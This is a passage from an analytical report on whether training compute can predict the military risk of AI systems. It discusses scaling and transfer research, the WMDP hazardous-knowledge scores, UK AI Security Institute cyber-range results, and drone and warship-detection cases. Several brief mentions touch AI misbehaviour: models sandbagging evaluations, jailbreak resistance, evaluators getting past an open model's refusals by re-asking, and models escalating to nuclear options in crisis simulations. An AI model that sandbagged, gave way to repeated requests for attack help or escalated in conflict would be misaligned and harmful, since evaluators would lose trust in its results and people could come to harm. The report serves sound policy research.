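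### What a 96.5% correlation covers

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) reports a rank correlation of 96.5% between training compute and general capability in base models, which have had only pre-training. This widely cited figure suggests a close link. A rank correlation measures how closely two orderings match, and it would be 100% if ranking the models by compute and by capability gave the same order.

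Their sample consisted of 27 openly available base models from families such as Llama, Qwen, Falcon and Gemma, with between half a billion and 180 billion parameters. They estimated compute mainly with the formula 6PD. To measure capability, they ran the models on twelve tests, including mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning, and combined the results into the single score that captured the most variation between models. That score accounted for 78% of the variation in the test results. (The study also covers tests of hazardous knowledge, which are closer to military use.)

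The correlation is so high partly because the models differ so much in size. Almost any sensible measure would place a model with half a billion parameters below one with 70 billion. Models closer in size are harder to rank. Yi 34B and Falcon 180B had almost identical capability scores, 2.74 and 2.75, although Falcon has more than five times as many parameters. Among models further trained for conversation, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 1.5 scored slightly above the 72-billion-parameter version.

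A simple model shows how much the range matters. Suppose that each model's capability equals what log10(C) predicts plus random noise, and that the noise is equally large at every scale. The share of variation that compute explains is then:

V / (V + n)

V is the variance of log10(C) in the sample, and n is the variance of the noise in the same units. If the models are spread evenly over k orders of magnitude, V is k²/12, which is 0.75 for three orders of magnitude. If we treat the 96.5% as an ordinary correlation, compute accounts for 0.965², or 93%, of the variation, which makes n about 0.055.

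For models spread over a single order of magnitude, V falls to 0.083 while n stays the same, so compute explains only 60% of the variation and the correlation drops to 0.78. For models spread over a factor of three, compute explains about 26% and the correlation is 0.5. The link between compute and capability is the same in all three samples, but the correlation falls because the differences in compute shrink relative to the noise.

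The noise in this example is probably too small for most purposes, because Ren and colleagues sampled only well-known models. If the 41-fold spread that Mertens and colleagues found within companies follows a bell curve, its standard deviation is about 0.63 on the logarithmic scale. With that much noise, a model with 1,000 times the compute of another is almost certain to be more capable. A model with ten times the compute has about an 87% chance of being more capable, and one with three times the compute has about a 70% chance. A compute boundary between two legal tiers would therefore reliably separate very large models from very small ones, but it would often put the less capable of two models in the higher tier.

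### Falling compute requirements

These comparisons are between models of about the same age. Over longer periods, better training methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated from more than 200 evaluations of language models between 2012 and 2023 that this compute had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

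At a rate of one halving every eight months, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 2^4.5, or about 23, in three years. This lowers log10(C) by 1.35. A model trained today with 10^24 operations would match the capability of one trained three years ago with 2.3 × 10^25, but its compute term, α log10(C), would be 1.35α lower. If a treaty left its cut-offs unchanged, more capable models would fall below them each year.

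Mertens and colleagues' newer figures suggest a similar pace. They estimate that methods shared across the industry made compute 7.5 times more productive between early 2023 and late 2024. Over about 20 months, that means the compute needed for a given result halved roughly every seven months. Compute efficiency seems to have improved more slowly in image recognition, which is closer to what many weapons do. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) cite an earlier finding that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years, or by half about every 15 months.

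| Halving time | Basis | Reduction over three years | Change in log10(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | Ho and colleagues, fast end of the interval | 147-fold | 2.17 |
| 7 months | Mertens and colleagues, shared methods | 35-fold | 1.55 |
| 8 months | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 23-fold | 1.35 |
| 14 months | Ho and colleagues, slow end of the interval | 6-fold | 0.77 |
| 15 months | Image classifiers, 2012 to 2019 | 5-fold | 0.72 |

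All these rates describe typical progress, and the most efficient developers have moved faster. Mertens and colleagues also identified the smallest model that could reach a fixed, fairly low score on MMLU-Pro. Among major developers, the compute required fell 50-fold over the study period. With smaller developers included, it fell almost 8,000-fold, or 3.9 units of log10(C). A state that wanted to stay under a cut-off would copy the most efficient method it could find, so the extreme cases may matter more for a treaty than the average.

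Researchers disagree about where the gains in training efficiency come from. The estimates of Ho and colleagues add up to a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. To try to explain it, Gundlach and colleagues removed modern techniques from a small model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. The techniques they tested explained less than a tenfold gain, and they estimate that others in the literature would add less than another tenfold.

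They traced most of the remainder to techniques whose benefit grows with scale, mainly the switch from LSTMs, an older type of language model, to transformers, the architecture behind today's large models. In their experiments, transformers had an advantage of about 8-fold at a modest level of performance and 29-fold at a more demanding one. Extrapolating to larger budgets, they attribute 88% of the gains they can explain, measured on a logarithmic scale, to this switch and to the better balance of parameters and data that Hoffmann and colleagues introduced. On this account, much of the apparent progress over time comes from spending more on compute, and developers with small budgets have gained much less.

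That conclusion rests on small experiments. The largest transformer that Gundlach and colleagues trained for their scaling comparison had 29 million parameters. A forum comment, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, objects that they tested only six innovations out of more than 40 and left out many that recent Chinese models use.

The finding also seems to conflict with the 8,000-fold gain for small models, which may be because the two studies measured different things. Gundlach and colleagues measured loss after initial training, while Mertens and colleagues measured test scores, which also reflect better data, fine-tuning and learning from larger models. Small language models may therefore have improved a great deal even if changes in architecture and training technique have helped small training runs much less. This means a treaty cannot use a single rate of progress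 to correct the compute term at every scale.

### Reinforcement learning and run-time compute

The scaling laws of Kaplan and Hoffmann describe only pre-training. Developers of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, add a stage of reinforcement learning that can greatly change a model's abilities while barely changing log10(C). For DeepSeek's R1, the training after pre-training was about a fifth of total training compute. Leaving it out would lower log10(C) by only 0.1, a trivial difference under the scaling laws.

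Adding the compute from the two kinds of training into one total therefore treats different things as equal. Heim and Koessler give this as another reason to count only pre-training, since the scaling laws don't justify a combined figure. But a treaty that followed their advice would not count a stage of training that developers use specifically to make models better at difficult tasks.

Training compute also excludes the compute used to run a model after release. Hooker lists several ways to improve results by using more compute at run time: having the model write out its reasoning, generating many answers and choosing the best, or giving the model longer documents to work from. She cites the same 5- to 20-fold range for these methods that Heim and Koessler cite for refinement, or 0.7 to 1.3 units of log10(C).

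The arithmetic of repeated attempts shows why the effect can be so large. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. If the model has 70 billion parameters and writes 10,000 tokens per attempt, the 50 attempts take about 7 × 10^16 operations, a tiny fraction of its training compute. Repeated attempts help only if the user can recognise a correct answer and tolerate the failures. Searching for a flaw in software usually meets both conditions, but identifying a target in the seconds before a strike meets neither.

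A score assigned before a model is used cannot include run-time compute, because the amount depends on the user. Heim and Koessler doubt that run-time compute changes the ranking of models much. They expect improvements after pre-training to make most models more capable without letting a weak one surpass several generations of larger ones, and they note that some techniques work better on larger models. They suggest that regulators allow for future improvements by setting thresholds about an order of magnitude lower. That would help with a threshold for general-purpose models, but an inspector still could not tell which of two models with similar training compute had benefited more from later work.

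### Is the relationship stable enough to govern by?

Hooker concludes that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, to support fixed thresholds. Her evidence includes a public ranking of open models, where the best daily scores among models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from an average of 39% to 77% in about two years. She also points out that two models with equal training compute get the same rating even if only one has had safety training.

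Some of Hooker's evidence is weaker than it looks because it compares parameters instead of compute. A model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens used more training compute than Gopher, which had 35 times as many parameters. Comparisons also depend on the choice of tests. Hooker writes that Llama-3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B, but Falcon leads by 2.75 to 0.43 in the combined score of Ren and colleagues. Her broader point about change over time doesn't depend on these examples, and the estimates of falling compute requirements support it.

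In their reply, Heim and Koessler accept that compute could become an even cruder measure, particularly if pre-training becomes less important. They argue that Hooker misjudges the purpose of thresholds, which is to serve as an initial filter that can tolerate many errors and that regulators can revise as methods improve. They also expect the relationship between compute and capability to weaken gradually, which would leave time for revision.

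They think the rate of algorithmic progress is an upper limit on how quickly thresholds need to fall. Thresholds could fall more slowly because defences may improve, and because a lower threshold would cover many more developers, most with fewer resources. This reasoning fits a civilian regulator better than an arms control body, which would have to assume that some of the newly capable states want the weapon.

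The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Hooker would keep compute as one measure in an index and examine the models that rank in roughly the top 5% to 10% each year. Heim and Koessler also want regulators to add other measures, especially tests of capability. Li and colleagues' formula is an index of the kind Hooker recommends, but it does not provide for change over time.

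Hooker's moving percentile would work poorly in a treaty. Some systems would always count as weapons, even in a year when none was dangerous. An older system could lose that status because newer ones ranked above it, even though it was no less destructive.

### Effective compute

Another way to account for better methods is to measure effective compute, which is the amount of training compute a developer would have needed to reach the same performance using the methods of some reference date. If a new model performs as well as an older model would have with four times its training compute, the new model has four times the older model's effective compute.

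The simplest correction uses only the date. With a halving time of eight months, each year adds 0.45 to the logarithm:

log10(effective C) = log10(C) + 0.45 × years since the reference date

A treaty body could apply a correction by date without testing anything. But uncertainty in the rate would make the score very uncertain over time. After five years, the confidence interval of Ho and colleagues would allow an addition of between 1.3 and 3.6. The correction would also treat all developers alike, even though Mertens and colleagues found that some companies got 60 times more out of their compute than small developers did.

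The alternative is to estimate the correction for each model from its performance, which requires choosing a performance measure. Loss is relatively easy to measure and changes smoothly, but it has the same weaknesses as training compute as a guide to harm. Test scores are closer to what matters, but they can change abruptly, and models can lower them by sandbagging. The correction also depends on which older method is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues show that the same series of models can appear to improve exponentially against one reference method and not at all against another.

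Heim and Koessler consider effective compute a somewhat better guide to risk than raw compute, but harder to measure, easier to circumvent and harder for outsiders to verify. Nobody can calculate it before training, because it depends on how the finished model performs. In 2024 they advised regulators not to use it yet, though they thought it suitable for companies' internal safety policies. Verification is harder still for a military model, because inspectors would need to test the model or learn how its developers trained it. Counting operations is attractive mainly because a state might allow the count while refusing both.

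## Whether general capability carries over to military tasks

A compute term can indicate military risk only if the abilities a model gains from a large training run are useful in war. If they are, a state could take a model trained on web pages and code and adapt it for intelligence work, planning or attack with little extra effort. Researchers use the word "transfer" when learning from one task carries over to another. They have measured it most carefully in language models, usually on tasks unrelated to weapons.

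### How pre-training makes up for scarce data

In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) measured how much training on English text helps a language model predict Python code. They trained models of many sizes, some only on Python and others on different text before fine-tuning them on Python. That earlier text was either English from books and websites or an equal mix of English and code in other programming languages. They also varied the amount of Python and tested every model on code not used in its training.

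They expressed the benefit of pre-training as an amount of data. The "effective data transferred", D_T, is the extra Python that a model of the same size would have needed to do equally well without pre-training. Suppose a pre-trained model fine-tuned on 1 million characters matches a model that learned from 100 million characters of Python alone. D_T is then 99 million characters. When Python was scarce, the results fitted a simple law:

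D_T = k · D_F^α · N^β

D_F is the amount of fine-tuning data in characters, N is the number of parameters and k is a constant. The exponents α and β have nothing to do with the weights in the risk formula. For the step from English to Python, Hernandez and colleagues found a k of 19,000, an α of 0.18 and a β of 0.38. For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, the law gives:

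D_T = 19,000 × 300,000^0.18 × 40,000,000^0.38 ≈ 1.4 × 10^8

According to the fitted law, training on English helped this model as much as about 140 million characters of Python would have, which is 475 times the amount of Python it was trained on. The measured curve puts the multiple closer to 1,000, so the fitted law is too low by about a factor of two in this case.

The benefit of pre-training grows with the size of the model. With 400 million parameters and the same 300,000 characters of Python, D_T rises to about 340 million. The benefit shrinks as real data becomes plentiful. When the smaller model has ten times as much Python, pre-training multiplies its data by about 72 instead of 475. Models trained only on Python stopped improving with size once they had exhausted a small dataset, while pre-trained models kept improving as their size increased.

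Armed forces often have few training examples. They may have a few dozen photographs of a new missile launcher, or a few hours of intercepted radio traffic in a rare dialect. If the law held for such material, they would need much less of it when starting from a large pre-trained model. This possibility is the best theoretical support for including a compute term in a military risk score.

Transferred data grows slowly with compute, though. If compute is split between model size and training data as Hoffmann and colleagues recommend, ten times the compute gives 3.2 times the parameters and only about 1.5 times the transferred data. Ten times the transferred data would take roughly 180,000 times the compute. These figures are rough because the experiment varied the size of the models but not the amount of English they were trained on.

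Changing the pre-training material had a larger effect than a tenfold increase in parameters. For models pre-trained on the mix of English and other code, k was 210,000 and α was 0.096, while β stayed at 0.38. With these values, the 40-million-parameter model in the example gains about 550 million characters, almost four times as much as from English alone. Ten times as many parameters would have raised the gain only 2.4 times. The compute term would not reflect which material the developer had used.

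Pre-training could also hurt performance. When Python data was abundant, small pre-trained models never caught up with small models trained only on Python, even with far more data than they should have needed. Hernandez and colleagues call this "ossification" and suggest that the early training makes the parameters less able to adapt to new data. They did not test whether better tuning would fix this or whether it affects large models. An army with years of its own drone video might still get better results by training a small detector on that video alone.

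None of these experiments involved a military task. They tested transfer only to Python, using one kind of architecture, and the models learned by predicting text, not from labelled examples or by trial and error. Hernandez and colleagues argue that English and Python differ enough for the results to be informative about transfer between distant kinds of data. But Python code, unlike a radar return, contains English in its comments and function names.

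### What more pre-training cannot reach

The law for Python gives no limit to what pre-training can contribute. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, used an equation that includes one:

L = (A / p^x + G) / f^y + E

L is the loss on the new task, p is the number of pre-training steps and f is the amount of fine-tuning data. E is the lowest possible loss, and A, x and y are fitted constants. As pre-training continues, A / p^x shrinks towards zero, but G, the "transfer gap", stays the same, and only more fine-tuning data can reduce the effect of G.

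Barnett took a model with 2.8 billion parameters at 15 stages of its pre-training and fine-tuned it on small samples from five sources, in 750 runs. The transfer gap, which limits how much pre-training can help on a given source, was 0.17 for recent mathematics papers, 0.60 for company emails and 1.31 for a statistics textbook. It was 2.57 for a set of invented biographies set in a fictional universe, whose facts could not have been in the pre-training data. Extra pre-training helped at a similar rate on all the sources, but stopped helping at very different points.

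By the end of pre-training, the fitted value of A / p^x had fallen to about 0.05 for the biographies, while the gap was 2.57. Unlimited further pre-training of that model could therefore remove only about 2% of the loss above the floor, compared with about 20% for the mathematics papers. Halving the biographies' loss above the floor through fine-tuning would take about 280 times as much text.

The biographies are a reasonable proxy for much of what an intelligence service wants to know. An opponent's call signs, unit positions and maintenance habits are not on the public web, so a model cannot learn them from it however long it trains. This supports Khlaaf and colleagues' emphasis on data in *Mind the Gap*. They also say that neural networks cannot solve tasks outside the range of their training data, and that narrow models built for one military purpose do better at it than general models.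 The first claim is too strong as a general rule, given how much training on English helped with Python.

Barnett tested only one size of model, so his results don't show whether larger models have smaller gaps. He thinks this is plausible, because Hernandez and colleagues and an earlier study of images both found that larger models transfer better. The gap is also an imperfect measure of distance from English. A house cat's genome had a gap of only 0.55, which Barnett attributes to the genome containing little for a language model to learn, not to any resemblance to English.

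### Hazardous knowledge

A military might start by using the knowledge a general model already contains. Ren and colleagues tested language models on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security that serves as a proxy measure of knowledge useful to an attacker. They compared the scores with general capability in 26 models trained for conversation, and with training compute in the 21 for which they had an estimate.

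The WMDP scores in this study are inverted because the aim was to measure safety, so a model that answers more questions correctly gets a lower score. The negative correlations in the table therefore mean that more capable models, and models with more training compute, know more hazardous material. The last row is a test of graduate-level science with normal scoring.

| Test | Correlation with general capability | Correlation with training compute |
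|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology (inverted) | −87.5% | −91.1% |
| WMDP, chemistry (inverted) | −81.1% | −83.0% |
| WMDP, computer security (inverted) | −86.0% | −85.7% |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 77.7% | 77.2% |

Compute correlated with hazardous knowledge at least as strongly as with ordinary scientific knowledge. With 21 models, the margin of error around the biology figure runs from roughly 79% to 96%, so small differences between the rows mean little. The wide range of model sizes also inflates the correlations, as it does the same study's 96.5% figure. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

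The same study suggests that models trained with more compute have more hazardous knowledge but are not better protected against misuse. Ren and colleagues tested three kinds of "jailbreak", inputs designed to make a model ignore its training to refuse harmful requests. The correlations between training compute and resistance to jailbreaks ranged from −9% to −23%, so models trained with more compute were, if anything, slightly less resistant, though the relationship was weak.

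WMDP questions test recall and understanding, but a weapons programme also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so a high score does not mean that a model's user could build a weapon. States with such programmes employ scientists who already know the answers, so the knowledge probably matters more for small groups than for the defence ministries that an arms treaty would bind. A developer could remove hazardous material from the training data, which would lower the danger and leave C almost unchanged.

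### Cyber operations

Cyberattack tests come closer to a real military task because the model has to carry out the operation. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the British government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, regards cyberattack ability as increasingly a by-product of general gains in programming and autonomy. If so, developers are producing a military capability without trying to.

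The AI Security Institute tests models on "ranges", simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into without human help. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours in total. In the Institute's April 2026 test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

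The AI Security Institute then built harder networks. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported results on the hardest one, which has stronger security controls and no planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the times and costs for three OpenAI models.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
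|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure. Besides running known attack tools, the two successful models formed and tested hypotheses and built or repaired their own tools. The Institute had not seen this on its ranges before. The Institute said the results support OpenAI's judgement that both models have reached its "Critical" level for cyber capability. OpenAI defines that level partly as the ability to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High".

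The conditions favoured the attacker. The Institute had the models' cyber safeguards switched off, no defenders were watching the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. A military target would have people trying to stop the intrusion. But a state that trained its own model would have no safeguards to get round.

As in other all-or-nothing tests, the jump from no successes to complete success probably exaggerates how sudden the change was. A second evaluator found a large but less abrupt difference. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges that involve real software and hardware. Success rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". (GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard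 challenges than on the easy ones, so the difficulty labels are only a rough guide.)

It is much harder to establish how much of this came from training compute. The testing firm Artificial Analysis notes that OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-6 Astra's parameter count, so outsiders cannot use it to calculate the number of training operations. In December 2026, Our World in Data reported Epoch AI's estimate of about 9.4 × 10^26 operations, the highest in Epoch AI's database, which gives a logarithm of 26.97.

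That figure is plausible given the hardware. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called this the company's first training run on more than 100,000 chips. If each chip ran at 40% of a peak speed of 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s, 100,000 of them would perform 9.4 × 10^26 operations in about 109 days.

To attribute the jump in cyber capability to compute, an analyst would need equally good training compute figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra. Epoch AI's database has no such figure for about half of its notable models, including many of the newest leading ones. Release order can't replace these figures. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* describes an earlier case in which OpenAI's newer flagship took less training compute than its predecessor. The cyber results are strong evidence that general capability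 carries over to attack, but much weaker evidence that an analyst could have used C to tell which of the three models could do it.

A state also doesn't have to train such a model itself, because anyone can download and modify an open-weight one. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models matched closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. In 2025 the gap was 6 to 10 months. GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese open model, matched Claude Opus 4.6 on 70 short tasks and the older Opus 4.5 on the cyber ranges. A long run on a range cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with either Claude model.

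Developers can monitor the use of a closed model and ban users, but they lose that control once they publish the parameters. The Institute overcame one open model's occasional refusals by asking again. A military user of such a model would get most of its abilities for the price of running it. The rule for counting a base model's compute would determine whether the user's score reflected that. The Institute warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber tests, and there are good reasons to expect less transfer where the data is not text.

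### Images and robots

Language models are well suited to software tasks because code and command lines are text, and the web contains a lot of both. General training data covers military imagery less well. A detector for satellite or drone images has to recognise particular equipment from above, often in bad light or under camouflage, and sometimes through an infrared sensor. A model can learn about edges, shapes and shadows from everyday photographs, but few of them show equipment such as a missile launcher under a camouflage net.

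Developers can try to fill the gap with synthetic images. Barnett borrowed his equation from a 2021 study by Hiroaki Mikami and colleagues of how well image models trained on synthetic images do on real ones. In this case, p measures training on synthetic images and f is the number of real ones. A developer can use compute to produce as many synthetic images as it wants, which drives A / p^x down. The transfer gap, G, comes from the differences between synthetic and real images, and only real images of the target can make up for it.

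*Mind the Gap*, by Khlaaf and colleagues, cites a proposal to use images from DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, to help Pentagon computers interpret what is happening on a battlefield. A large general-purpose model would then contribute to a weapon system without being part of it. A detector trained on those images could be as small as any other, and under the European rules its training compute, C, would not include the compute used to train DALL-E.

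An opponent will also try to deceive the detector, and general accuracy may be a poor guide to how well it resists. Ren and colleagues compared results across 63 image classifiers that developers had specially trained to resist manipulation. Accuracy on ordinary photographs had a 97.9% correlation with performance on unaltered photographs that are difficult for image models, but a −41.8% correlation with performance on images with small changes calculated to cause mistakes. The classifiers that were more accurate on ordinary photographs thus tended to do worse under deliberate attack. Calculating the changes requires detailed access to the model, so this is a stricter test than paint or decoys. The comparison used accuracy rather than compute, but it shows that an improvement on ordinary images need not carry over to a battlefield where an opponent is trying to deceive the model.

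Data is even scarcer for robot control, because a real robot gathers experience slowly and breaks when it makes mistakes. Developers therefore train control software in simulators, where more compute allows more practice. Hernandez and colleagues cite a robot hand that OpenAI trained in simulation to solve a Rubik's cube as a task where real data costs far more than simulated data. Compute can replace real experience to the extent that the simulator gets the physics right. If it models wind gusts or motor wear incorrectly, the software will learn the wrong behavior however long it trains.

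Barnett suggests that the size of this gap may largely determine how hard general-purpose robotics will be. He offers this as speculation, and his experiments did not involve robots. If he is right, two drone programmes with the same training compute could produce very different aircraft, depending on how closely each simulator matched real flight and how much real flight data each programme had.

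### Commercial models in military hands

Armed forces have begun to adopt general-purpose models, though public accounts rarely describe what the models contribute. The best-known case is the American operation to capture the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Policies for Defense and Security*, say that the operation used Anthropic's model Claude and was the first classified American military operation to use AI. Their report is a student project for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research and relies on press coverage.

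It also says that nobody has confirmed how Claude was used and that Anthropic declined to comment. Claude might have summarised documents, translated messages, helped plan the raid or done something more routine. These uses would imply very different levels of risk from the same model with the same C. The student authors add that Anthropic's terms forbid violent or destructive use, and that the Pentagon was reviewing its partnership with the company. Outsiders cannot check the claim that this was the first such use, since any earlier classified uses would also have been secret.

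The evidence from other countries is similar. According to Grantland and colleagues, the Chinese state-owned arms maker Norinco showed an autonomous combat vehicle in early 2025 that ran on a model from DeepSeek. The model could be steering the vehicle or only turning spoken orders into commands, so this example is weak evidence about whether general capability carries over to robot control. They also cite an assessment that outsiders cannot judge with confidence how mature China's military AI is.

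France has been more open about its plans. Its armed forces ministry has agreements with the French company Mistral AI for models, software and services. The work starts with maritime surveillance and should expand into intelligence, cyber operations and communications networks. Most of these jobs already involve working with text and data on screens, and general training should transfer best to that kind of work.

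These cases show that governments expect general-purpose models to be useful and will pay for them, but nobody has published a comparison that tests whether a model with ten times the training compute would have been more useful. Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, which Israel used in Gaza, are among the best-documented targeting systems, and Khlaaf and colleagues point out that they were specialised systems that relied on personal data, rather than general-purpose models.

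### The hypothesis that compute matters more in military AI

Fujimoto and Benz hypothesise that compute tracks specific risks more closely in military AI than elsewhere, but they have not yet tested this. The idea has some political appeal, because limits on compute for all advanced AI are contentious. Such limits could slow innovation, invade privacy or concentrate power. Fujimoto and Benz think that limiting only military systems would avoid much of the opposition. They propose that, if research confirms the link, participating countries build tamper-resistant systems to monitor the compute that goes into military AI, much as inspectors monitor nuclear sites.

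The proposal for experiments on autonomous weapons, tactical decisions and strategic planning does not specify which systems to test, how to score them or how strong a correlation would count as confirmation.

The most obvious test would be to estimate C for existing military systems and compare the correlation between compute and risk with the correlation among civilian models. If the true correlation were 0.8 for military systems and 0.6 for civilian ones, the standard formula for comparing two correlations shows that researchers would need almost 100 systems in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The two groups would also have to cover a similar range of compute. Collecting enough military systems would be difficult because few defence ministries would supply any.

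Researchers could avoid both problems by training the models themselves, as Hernandez and colleagues did. They could fine-tune a series of models with increasing pre-training compute on the same fixed set of military data, measure each model's performance on a realistic task, and then repeat the experiment with more data. If performance kept rising with compute while the data stayed fixed, the compute term would have a sound basis for that task. If performance levelled off until the researchers added data, Khlaaf and colleagues would be closer to the truth. The result could easily differ between planning a cyberattack and flying a drone.

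Strategic planning poses a further difficulty because the risk may come from a model's poor judgement rather than its skill. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2024 experiment in which five language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five showed some tendency to escalate, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. A later study of 12 newer models found that stronger reasoning did not solve the problem. A test of planning skill alone would miss this danger, so the proposed study would have to measure the tendency to escalate separately and see whether it rises or falls with compute.

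## Weapons and military systems that need little compute

Some military AI is small enough to run on the drone it steers, and this is the strongest evidence against judging military risk by training compute. Gupta and Reddie (2026) make the case most directly in *The LLM Mirage*, named for the belief that threats to national security grow in proportion to the compute used to train the biggest large language models (LLMs). They argue that a state can get a dangerous capability from a model trained for a single task, using specialised data and widely available hardware. A rule that applied only above a high compute threshold would not cover such a model.

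The paper's two main examples are the AI models on Ukrainian drones and a Chinese collection of warship photographs called Zhousidun. Both support its argument, but less neatly than the paper suggests.

### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

Gupta and Reddie write that Ukraine is deploying models with millions of parameters "at scale" on Jetson Orins, small computers made by Nvidia. They cite *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 report by Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank. The report draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with drone and software makers.

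The report confirms that Ukrainian companies train small models on small datasets so the models will run on cheap chips, and retrain them as conditions at the front change. But it gives no parameter counts, and the only aircraft it links to the Jetson Orin is Vector, a German reconnaissance drone. Some hardware is far cheaper than the Orin. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law makes a guidance module, with a camera and a small computer board, for about $50 to $100.

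Gupta and Reddie also describe the drone models as about 1,000 times smaller than the smallest LLMs. Taken literally, that figure is too high, because a detector the size of YOLOv5s has about 70 times fewer parameters than the half-billion-parameter language models that Ren and colleagues tested. Gupta and Reddie also say that a Jetson Orin is 14 times less powerful than Nvidia's H200, but this comparison concerns the computer that runs the model. A developer can train the model on much larger machines and then install it on a small one.

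The best-documented use is terminal guidance, in which a pilot selects a target and the drone's onboard computer flies the last stretch. This helps because pilots normally fly small attack drones by watching video from the drone's camera, and jamming near the target often cuts the connection. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a drone from The Fourth Law that takes over for the last 500 metres, and reports that dozens of Ukrainian military units use it. The company's founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, told NPR that this AI is "very different" from the kind that runs in data centres.

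According to CSIS, autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that reach their target from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. CSIS calls this a three- to fourfold improvement, but its figures allow for a 3.5-fold to eightfold increase. Interviewees from several military organisations and companies agreed on the figures, though some of those companies sell the systems, and CSIS describes no controlled comparison. The best pilots have less to gain because they already succeed 30% to 50% of the time without help. A strike counts as a success if it lands within a "reasonable radius" of the target, and it may leave a tank damaged but repairable.

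The phrase "at scale" somewhat overstated the case when the CSIS report came out. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. The most recent totals show how much drones matter, but they don't show how much of the damage depends on AI, because they don't separate drones with AI guidance from those that a pilot steers all the way. *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback* (Averre, 2026) reports the defence ministry's claim of more than 2 million drone hits so far in 2026, with the monthly count rising from about 105,800 in January to 257,264 in October. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, puts drones' share of battlefield strikes at 95%.

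CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* finds that no country has fielded a drone that can plan its route, find a target and choose how to strike it using only its own computer, although Russia's V2U comes closest.

### The Zhousidun dataset

In *Open-Source Assessments of AI Capabilities*, Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024) describe a dataset called Zhousidun, which their laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, came across in August 2023 on a public website for sharing training images. Zhousidun, "Zeus's shield", is a Chinese name for Aegis, the radar and missile system on many American and allied warships. The dataset contains 608 pictures of destroyers and frigates, many from news outlets and Google Earth, with boxes drawn around the radars and missile launchers. Most research on ship detection is about finding whole ships, so labels on these particular parts suggested a military interest.

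*The LLM Mirage* states as fact that the dataset was made to train a model to identify and target those parts. The earlier paper, whose six authors include the same two, is more careful. The name of the account that posted the images pointed to ShanghaiTech University, but whoever made the dataset could have been an academic, a navy computer scientist or a student hoping to impress a defence employer.

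To test such data, Gupta and colleagues trained a standard open detector on it. The detector scored 0.926 on the dataset's own test images, using a 0-to-1 measure that rewards finding every labelled part and penalises false alarms. Its score fell to 0.45 on computer-generated images of a destroyer at sea, shown from the many angles a drone or satellite might have. In these images, 87% of its detections were right, but it found only 26% of the parts. From angles like a satellite's, it found 18%.

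They concluded that the detector had "limited targeting capabilities" and that no military was likely to field it. They expected that pre-training and a small number of real images could greatly improve it, but did not test this. Zhousidun is therefore good evidence that it takes little to start developing such a weapon, though it hardly suggests that anyone has a working one.

Training the detector certainly took little compute. Even with the largest standard YOLOv5 model, which takes 206 billion operations to process an image, 300 passes over all 608 images would take 1.1 × 10^17 operations, a logarithm of 17.1. If the developer started from a detector already trained on everyday photographs, and that earlier training were counted too, the logarithm would be about 19.3. For the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier examples, the logarithm of training compute is 24.8.

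### Why the models can be small

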